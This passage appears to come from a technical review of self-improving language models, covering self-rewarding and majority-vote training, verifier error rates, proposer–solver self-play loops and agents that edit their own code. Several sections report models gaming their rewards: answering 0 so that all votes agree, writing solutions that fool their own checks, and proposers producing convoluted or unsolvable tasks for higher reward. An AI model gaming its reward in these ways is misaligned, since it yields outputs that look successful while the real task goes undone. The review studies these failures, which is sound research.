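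Later experiments support this. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a self-rewarding model's win rate rose by 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth. A version also trained on pairs of better and worse judgments still gained 4 points in the fourth round, so the slowdown was probably due partly to a judge that didn't improve fast enough. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judging Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in the third round. The researchers suspected that reusing the same prompts every round contributed to the drop.

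Another cause is that the best and worst answers become too similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, point out that the DPO update is proportional to

∇ log π(better answer) − ∇ log π(worse answer)

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. If the two answers are nearly the same, the terms cancel and the model learns almost nothing. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in quality between the paired answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size. Taking the worse answers from the original model kept the pairs apart. Together with better answers from a temporary, further-trained model, this gave a win rate of 29.4% after two rounds, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar compute.

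Updates that shrink toward zero would explain why a model stops improving, but not why it gets worse. The decline may come from the judge's errors, which matter more when the two answers being compared are almost equally good.

### Majority votes

For questions with short answers, a vote among the model's own answers can replace a judge. Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and rewarded those that matched the most common one. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on held-out tests as one trained with the known answers. At its peak, it was about twice as accurate as before training.

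The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy on this set peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with the known answers eventually reached. It then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. Training for more than two passes through one of the other sets led to a similar collapse.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of such a collapse. A model with 3 billion weights correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. It received full reward both times because all its sampled answers agreed.

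A study by He and colleagues compared voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence. With all five methods, performance rose early and fell later. Tuning the settings mostly changed when the fall came, and even the most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Among the confidence rewards, the one for an answer's total probability led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. The one for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

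### Sharpening

Voting helps at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single sample, at least on questions where the model leans towards the truth. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 60% of the time. The chance that at least three of five votes are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

If the model learns to reproduce the result of the vote, it becomes right 68% of the time. A model that starts at 40% falls to 32% by the same calculation. The table repeats the process:

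| Round | Starts at 60% | Starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of process sharpening: training shifts probability towards the answers in which the model is already most confident. Whether accuracy rises depends on how often the favoured answer is right. For example, a model might favour the right answer on 70% of questions, giving it 60% of the time, and favour a wrong answer on the rest, where it is right 40% of the time. Once the model always gives its favoured answer, its average accuracy has risen from 54% to 70%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, accuracy stays at 50% even as the model becomes certain of every answer.

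He and colleagues proved that majority-vote training pushes the probability of the model's initial most common answer towards 1, provided that this answer remains the most common and each update makes it more probable. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

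### From sharpening to collapse

If the model's answers to each question sharpened separately, accuracy would level off, as it does at 70% in the example above. A model can only end up answering 0 to everything if training on one question affects its answers to others.

The number of problems therefore matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, the same model trained for 600 steps stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In one test with 32 problems, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of them, yet the model still improved on unrelated problems. Training on a few problems seems to change the model only locally, while training on a large set pushes it towards a shared shortcut. This makes majority voting safer for adapting a model to a small test than for long training on a large dataset.

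In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), removing the part of the update that many questions had in common prevented collapse entirely, and adding it back caused collapse again. The risk grew with the size of the training set and the model's initial entropy. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even in much longer runs. The theory's predictions ranked runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they would collapse. Extra data can also lower the risk, because sharpening on some questions can improve the answers to others.

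Wrong majority votes still matter in large training runs. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before performance collapsed, and ignoring questions whose majority answer was wrong kept training stable. But identifying those questions requires knowing the right answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using known answers for only a small set of questions and stopping training when accuracy on that set peaks.

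*Co-rewarding* (2025) instead compares the model's answers across differently worded versions of each question. Voting this way stayed accurate on several Qwen models for which ordinary voting collapsed. A model could still win every vote by answering 0 to everything.

### The gap between judging and generating

A model can learn from its own answers only if it can pick out better ones than it usually produces. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation–verification gap as how much better a model's answers are after the model has filtered or reweighted them. In the first round of the voting example, the gap is 8 points for the model that starts at 60% and −8 points for the one that starts at 40%. The gap closes as training succeeds, because a vote among identical answers adds nothing. Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap grows steadily with pre-training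 compute, so larger models may have more to gain.

The gap should be widest where checking is much easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues used the puzzle Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. A model marked its own solutions as right or wrong and was rewarded for the ones it accepted. Around step 200, the marks became less accurate as the model learned to produce wrong solutions that passed its own check. The marks' accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A version of the model trained to follow instructions was more reliable at this than the base model, which worked with only one of two checking prompts.

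### How many errors can a verifier make?

Even a program with access to known answers makes mistakes. It may reject a correct formula written in an unusual form, or accept a faulty program because the tests are too weak. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier's quality with a quantity called Youden's index:

J = (share of right answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

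If w is the probability that the model answers wrongly, training changes it at the rate

dw/dt = −η · J/σ(w) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ(w) is the spread of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over. In experiments with a 3-billion-weight model writing Python, accuracy rose or fell on either side of J = 0, as predicted.

A majority vote on a two-answer question is an extreme case. J is 1 when the majority is right, because the vote accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and −1 when the majority is wrong.

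Rad and colleagues conclude that verifier errors affect the speed of learning but not the end result, as long as J stays above zero. The slowdown can still be large. Late in training with a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of training steps, so the total number of steps has to roughly triple to cut that share to a tenth. If the verifier rejects some right answers, the share falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same cut takes ten times as many steps.

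Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how errors in checking answers affect training on short Python problems. They randomly inverted the test results for whole groups of answers to the same problem, choosing new groups each time. With no errors, training raised an 8-billion-weight model's validation score, which is based on the share of tests passed, from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score stayed within 1 point of that, and with 30% it was 2 points lower. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, so a loss of almost 3 points at 20% would also fit the data.

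The score dropped substantially when 40% of the groups were inverted. Inverting a share p of the groups leaves 1 − 2p of the learning signal on average, which is 60% at p = 0.2 but only 20% at p = 0.4. J is still positive at p = 0.4, so Rad and colleagues' theory would predict a full recovery with enough training, but these runs had a fixed length.

The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. At an error rate of 10%, the final score fell to between 0.85 and 0.86 when results were inverted separately for each answer or test, compared with 0.88 when the errors affected whole groups. The best score was 0.87 when a 30-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results and 0.70 when a 4-billion-parameter one did, though each figure comes from a single run.

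A verifier's random errors tend to average out, but a blind spot doesn't. The table shows repeated rounds of filtering for the earlier example, in which the model is right 30% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones (J = 0.7). In each round, the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers. In the last column, all the wrong answers the verifier accepts contain one kind of mistake that it never catches.

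| Round | Right answers, random errors | Right answers, one blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 98% | 61% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 43% |

After one round, the only wrong answers left are those that exploit the verifier's blind spot. The verifier accepts all of them but still only 90% of the right ones, so J (the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones) is now −0.1 and accuracy falls. Measuring J only before training would not have revealed this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic verifier errors could slow learning, stop it early or reverse it, and neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted which would happen.

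Ordinary test suites may be less dangerous than this example. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with real tests that let some faulty programs through, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow, even when training ran twice as long. But nearly half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

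In Rad and colleagues' equation, a model that never answers correctly (w = 1) does not change, because training can only reinforce correct answers that the model sometimes produces. If the model has several correct methods, the more general form of the equation predicts that the one that was most probable at the start will displace the others. Training can therefore make a model more reliable while reducing the variety of its solutions, much as plain data loops lose the tails of their distributions.

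*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models did better when both had many attempts. The base models could also already generate the kinds of reasoning the trained models used. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, added new kinds of reasoning.

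*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. In another run, however, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so short experiments can underestimate what training adds.

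The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the model can now solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Hardly any result would qualify, because language models give almost every text some tiny probability. If a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is about 0.03%. If training then made the model solve that problem routinely, that would be a new ability for anyone using it.

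By this practical standard, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with 4 billion weights solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 puzzles of the same kind, it solved all 100 test puzzles. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found smaller gains on mathematics problems that the base models had not solved. Even with 1,024 attempts, models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a modest share of these problems, while models trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

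*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain why there is evidence for both sides. It tracked which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. During ordinary training, the model became able to solve some new problems but lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. Training only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong raised the total above the base model's on difficult tests. The model may still be able to solve such problems, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail eight times in a row about 85% of the time.

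A model can train on its own answers without losing variety. ReST-EM improved PaLM 2's results at every number of attempts per problem that Singh and colleagues tested. They restarted from the base model in each round and limited the number of solutions per problem, which may have helped.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes similarly mixed results from ProRL, a method that trains models for much longer than usual. The longer training kept extending what models could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but progress levelled off on others. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but argues that the strongest cases combine it with search, interaction or new information, which let the model reach answers it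 would almost never have sampled alone.

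## What keeps self-play stable when the model writes its own tasks?

A model can get past the limits of a fixed list of questions by writing new ones itself, as proposer, and answering them, as solver. Both roles can keep improving as long as the proposer finds suitable tasks, but many of these loops level off or collapse. The most careful experiment on the causes suggests that stability depends more on which tasks a system lets into the training data than on how it rewards answers, although the experiment used only one small model.

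### One model in two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single language model as both proposer and solver. Their loop works as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a short Python program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs.
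3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

In some tasks the solver predicts a program's output. In others it finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples, half of which it can't see. People supplied only one starting task, a program that returns its input unchanged.

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

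reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task, the reward for that task is 0.5 when four succeed and 0.875 when only one does. The reward is zero when all eight succeed or all eight fail. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks the solver can still manage, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

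The table shows average scores before and after training, on tests that people wrote:

| Starting model | Programming (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-weight model averaged 50.4% across mathematics and programming. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems selected by people, averaged 48.6%. Mathematics improved more than programming even though every training task was a program. Some of the mathematics gain may come from ability the starting model already had but wasn't using, because an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size already scored 37.0% in mathematics.

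The "zero" in the name refers to training tasks. The starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text, and Python supplied an external signal for every task and answer.

### Doing without the interpreter

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter as well. Their proposer writes questions, and the solver's most common answer to each counts as correct. The proposer gets the most reward when half of the solver's answers match the most common one, and loses some reward for writing near-duplicate questions. Huang and colleagues report that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights gained 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning after three rounds, and that the 8-billion-weight version gained 3.81 points in general reasoning.

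This reward steers the proposer towards questions that divide the solver, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the same loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples, and selects tasks of medium difficulty from both generated and human questions.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a third role, the judge, which scores both questions and answers. A question enters the training pool only if the judge rates its quality at least 0.7 out of 1. A 3-billion-weight model that started from 16 questions it had written itself improved from 55.3% to 58.5% on a broad set of tests. When given 967 real questions as examples, without their answers, it reached 59.9%.

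Chen and colleagues report that performance kept improving for over 250 training steps, compared with 45 solver steps for R-Zero. This is encouraging, but R-Zero's reported run ended at 45 steps, and it might have continued longer without failing. The judge is also a weak safeguard for long runs. It is rewarded only for formatting its score correctly, so nothing in its own training makes the scores more accurate.

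The filter on questions still helped. Without it, the overall average fell from 59.9% to 56.2%. Most of the drop was on tests unlike the 967 example questions, where the average fell from 44.0% to 33.1%.

### Seven runs, with and without a gate

Absolute Zero treated the check on new tasks as routine preparation. Pu and colleagues tested whether this check, the data gate, kept the loop stable. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, and varied the proposer's reward, the solver's reward and the gate.

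The solver's reward came either from the program's real output or from agreement among the solver's own answers. The proposer always earned more for tasks that the solver got wrong. One version judged the solver's answers against the real output, and the other judged them against the output the proposer claimed. The gate that controlled which tasks could enter was essentially Absolute Zero's run-twice check. With the gate off, any task in a readable format could enter.

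They repeated the experiment on a matching task in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y)) gives 12 when x is 3 and y is 4. The model had never seen this language, and every valid expression has exactly one whole-number answer, so neither prior knowledge nor ambiguous output could explain the results.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Twin language |
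|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

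On Python, the model learned with the gate even when neither role's reward used the real output, but without the gate its accuracy fell below 0.01 even when both rewards used that output. Models trained with the gate also improved at finding inputs and writing code, which they hadn't trained on, while models trained without it got worse at both.

The gate is an external signal. In the third run, Python removed every task that had no definite answer, although it gave the solver no feedback on whether its answers were right.

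On the twin language, only the solvers that learned from agreement collapsed. It is less clear whether the gate helped the other solvers. Pu and colleagues count a score of 0.60 with the gate as learning and 0.58 without it as no change, but on a test of 150 questions those scores differ by three questions. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are much too large to be noise from a test of this size.

### Two routes to collapse

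A solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers can settle on a wrong one, as can also happen with majority votes on fixed questions. For example, if a program prints 9 but the solver predicts 7 in ten of sixteen attempts and 9 in two, each 7 earns a reward of 10/16 and each 9 earns 2/16. Training then favours 7 until all the answers agree and the model stops learning from that task.

Tasks with no definite answer make this worse. Careful reasoning tends to lead different attempts at a valid program to the same correct output, but when the program is broken, the easiest way to agree is to repeat a stock answer, which can then spread to other tasks. Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks ended up earning higher rewards than clean ones, so the reward couldn't reliably filter them out.

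A solver that learns from real outputs collapses for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer began to write programs whose output depended on things the solver couldn't know. For example, a program might print a set of words, which Python may list in a different order each time it runs. The system records one order as correct and marks every other order wrong. As such programs fill the pool, the reward becomes a worse measure of the solver's reasoning. This can't happen in the twin language, where every valid expression has a single answer.

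The proposer had an incentive to write such programs, because Pu and colleagues' reward is highest when the solver fails, even if nobody could solve the task. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a task that the solver never gets right, so without a gate, its reward might work somewhat better than theirs. It would probably still have trouble with a program that has two possible outputs, because the task would appear to be of medium difficulty.

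Without a gate, solvers that learned from agreement collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the real outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that such a proposer writes cleaner, clearer programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to converge, and that the answers can converge on something false when the solver's reward isn't based on the real outputs. With the gate on, the same two rewards led to an accuracy of 0.67.

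They didn't test the explanation separately, and the results in the twin language offer it little support. The run with the truthful proposer ended at 0.38 in that language, and the other ended at 0.18. A truthful proposer may speed up collapse only in some settings, or the difference in speed on Python may have been due to chance, since the paper gives only one result for each combination.

### A small leak

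Real filters are rarely perfect, so Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the failed programs through. Both roles used the rewards that don't depend on real outputs. When no failed programs got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks was 0.16. Letting 5% through raised the gap to 0.44, but accuracy on new output-prediction tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. An ordinary test would therefore not have revealed that the training reward had become misleading.

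Accuracy on the trained task fell from 0.65 to almost zero when the leak increased from 20% to 40%, but the average score on a mixed set of tests dropped below its starting level only when the leak reached 70%.

If the gate lets through 5% of failing programs, much more than 5% of the new tasks can be bad. Suppose 90 out of 100 proposed programs fail. On average, the gate admits 4.5 of them along with the 10 valid ones, so about 31% of the new tasks are bad. If the proposer then writes more failing programs, that share rises even if the gate doesn't change. This feedback may be why the loop collapsed at an error rate that should be safe according to theory for noisy verifiers on fixed tasks.

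To test whether bad tasks are harmful only at the start, Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that kept the strict gate. But the run with a 5% leak from the beginning reached 0.668. It would be strange if the same leak did much more harm when it started later, so runs with identical settings may vary a lot. Repeating them would show how precisely the experiment identifies which leak rates are harmful.

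### The plateau behind a strict gate

The gate prevented collapse but didn't keep the model improving. In the run where both roles used real outputs, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer was contributing new tasks. It then rose more slowly as the solver repeated old tasks, and stopped rising at about step 440.

Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals were usable even with a strict gate, and loosening the gate didn't ease the shortage. The usable share stayed flat for leaks of up to 20% and rose only in runs where the solver had already broken down. Pu and colleagues conclude that usable proposals ran short because few tasks were still at the right difficulty for the solver. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside or planning task difficulty more deliberately.

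These results come from one 4-billion-weight model and one family of tasks, since the twin language poses the same kind of problem as the Python task. The runs lasted at most 700 steps, while the most stable majority-vote training on fixed questions collapsed only after about 1,000, so a gate might only delay that kind of collapse. The experiment also didn't test one of the four reward combinations with the gate on, though there is no obvious reason to expect a different result.

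### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can pass every check but still be useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues studied this problem in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They wanted a 7-billion-weight model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem still unproved, the proposer wrote an easier, related one, and the solver tried to prove both. Lean checked the proofs, so the solver couldn't earn a reward for an invalid one.

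The proposer received a higher reward for theorems that the solver proved only occasionally. Over a long run, it learned to produce long, convoluted statements, often several claims joined by "or". Such statements made up under 10% of the original theorems but nearly all of the generated ones, and conclusions became almost ten times as long. The solver had more provable problems to practice on, but they did little to help it prove its target theorems.

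Bailey and colleagues addressed this with a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is the theorem's difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score, so a hard but irrelevant or unclear theorem gets a low reward. With the guide, the generated theorems stayed close to the originals in length and form.

The guide improved results only modestly. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of theorems it would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and these estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning remained without the guide, but it disappeared when the proposer also stopped seeing the unproved theorems. Linking each practice problem to an unproved theorem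 therefore seems to have mattered more than scoring its style.

Those goals and part of the guide's judgement came from outside the loop. Bailey and colleagues read generated theorems during a long trial run, identified their flaws, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize those flaws. They also fine-tuned the guide on 2,048 examples from another model so that its scores would be readable.

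Freezing the proposer prevented it from gaming its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer could write. Freezing the proposer did worse than training it without a guide, even though the unguided proposer partly gamed its reward.

The solver can also make self-play unstable. With one common training method, its attempts at each theorem quickly became almost identical, so it proved the theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved at most half the time.

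Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as a network in which related ones are linked. If the network is well connected, the number of proved theorems grows exponentially even if the proposer moves from theorem to theorem at random. Chen and Li suggest rewarding the diversity of the whole set of theorems to keep the proposer away from artificially complex ones. The growth result depends on assumptions about the network and the prover, so it shows that lasting progress is possible, but it doesn't show that current systems will achieve it.

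### Running out of things to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that gaming is a symptom. In their view, a loop stalls when its new data contains no more structure that the model is able to learn. To define this, they take the model P that minimises

|P| + average of log(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the model's description and X is the data. The search covers only models within a fixed limit on size and computing time. The length of the best model's description is the learnable information, and the second term is whatever still looks random to it. A million copies of the same digit contain almost no learnable information, because a very short description covers them. A million random digits also contain almost none, because no description helps. Useful training data lies in between.

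A model can learn from tasks it wrote itself because its computing time is limited. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding the two factors from 8,633 alone is much harder. A proposer can therefore write a problem and know its answer without being able to solve it when given only the problem. Training the solver on such problems can turn knowledge the model already has into a skill it lacked.

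Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting progress needs a proposer and verifier that improve along with the solver, a model whose size or thinking time grows, and a way to seek new information. Their experiments are small. In an Absolute Zero-style loop, their estimate of learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that more learnable information would have led to better results. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that some learnable structure may be irrelevant to the task.

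Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure. After each round, they train a small separate model on that round's questions and answers, and then compare how well it predicts the next round's:

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the old round

If the loss is 2.0 on the old round and 2.3 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. A gain near zero means that the new round looks much like the last one. Wang and colleagues followed six methods for 15 rounds, and all of them rose, levelled off and declined. Four of them appear here:

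| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop with known answers | 43.0% (4) | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% (9) | 36.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% (9) | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% (9) | 44.3% |

In each of the six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once the gain had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Using accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop gave a slightly higher average, 47.0%, but requires problems with known answers.

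The plain loop is the most informative case because it got worse even though its answers were checked against known solutions. The share of problems it could solve in at least one of eight attempts fell from a peak of 75.4% to 55.6%.

The paper describes these figures as accuracy on the MATH test, but they don't match the 79.4% that its main comparison gives for R-Zero on that test, so the change within each run is more meaningful than the level. Wang and colleagues used the same verifier for every method, so their version of Absolute Zero may have lacked the Python checks that protected the original. Its decline is therefore weak evidence against a strict gate.

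### Telling the explanations apart

Under all four explanations, rewarding correct answers isn't enough to keep self-play stable. Pu and colleagues' solver collapsed even with a truthful reward, Bailey and colleagues' proposer drifted although Lean checked every proof, and performance declined in Wang and colleagues' plain loop even though the answers were known. In all four, an unguided proposer also eventually stops supplying useful tasks. The explanations seem to conflict largely because they address different failures, since invalid tasks can severely degrade a model, while valid but useless ones mostly limit its improvement.

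Bailey and colleagues differ from Wang and colleagues on why a loop stalls once every task is valid. Bailey and colleagues' run without a guide could help test the two explanations. If its theorems kept getting longer and stranger, Wang and colleagues' measure might stay well above zero because strange text is hard to predict, even though the solver was learning little from it. That would suggest novelty is a poor measure of useful information. If the measured gain had instead fallen to zero before the theorems became convoluted, gaming would look more like a result of running out of material.

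Another test would take Pu and colleagues' model at the point where it stopped improving and continue training with outside tasks, with a guide, with a larger model, or with no change. If the model lacks new information, outside tasks should restart progress. If the proposer is gaming its reward, a guide should help even without new material. Wang and colleagues tried the first option after their own method stopped improving. Training on selected outside questions raised its average in mathematics from 53.6% to 55.7%, which fits the shortage of information but doesn't rule out other explanations.

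It would also help to vary the gate and the proposer's reward independently, with the same model, in both Python and Lean. *CompassPlay* (2026) has a suitable design for varying the reward, since it changes only the proposer's reward and leaves verification to Python or Lean. If a better reward kept the loop stable with the gate off, Pu and colleagues' main conclusion would hold only for the rewards they tested.

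## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own code?

A coding agent can improve without training by editing the program around its language model, such as its prompts and tools. But a bad edit can damage its ability to make later edits. Running each new version on test problems provides the external signal, as the Python interpreter did for self-written tasks. Whether the agent then improves depends a lot on what happens to versions that do badly.

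### A program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is a program too, it can work on itself:

I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Here I(t) is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by the quality of the programs it produces on a practice task. The task was to find a hidden rule in strings of ten zeros and ones when some example labels were wrong.

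The average score on held-out problems rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. GPT-3.5 had started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65% to 61%, but only 3 of 25 GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%.

GPT-3.5 often proposed sensible methods, such as genetic algorithms, but implemented them badly. Some of its improvers replaced random strings in the programs they edited, which did little damage to a short solution but more to the improver's own longer code. STOP kept only one improver at a time, so a damaged improver had to write its own replacement.

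An improver that GPT-4 produced in four rounds also beat the original on five unfamiliar tasks. It scored 75% on a logic problem, compared with 21% for the original, but only 22.1%, compared with 20.6%, on an assignment problem similar to scheduling. These models are long out of date, but it remains true that the same loop can make an improver better or worse, depending on how good the model's edits are.

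### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test and kept an archive of earlier versions to return to. Their loop works as follows:

1. Start the archive with one simple agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.
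2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
3. Have a second model read the log of a task the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
5. Test the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents get 200 tasks in total.
6. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

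An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

where α is its score and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the loop picks it more often.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method, with Polyglot scores from a 50-task subset:

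| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) | Children able to edit code, SWE-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 | |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 | 51.3 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 | |
| No archive, latest working agent is the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 | 32.5 |

On SWE-bench, the full method gained 30 points, and a version whose editor never improved gained 19. Self-modification added the other 11, but without an archive it gained only 3. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a method that keeps only the current best would have discarded them. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot gave similar results, but the SWE-bench comparison seems to rest on one run of each version, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

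Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering. The starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, while a later version could replace a single passage. The final agent also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. It performed about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, so part of the improvement was catching up with existing designs from a deliberately simple start.

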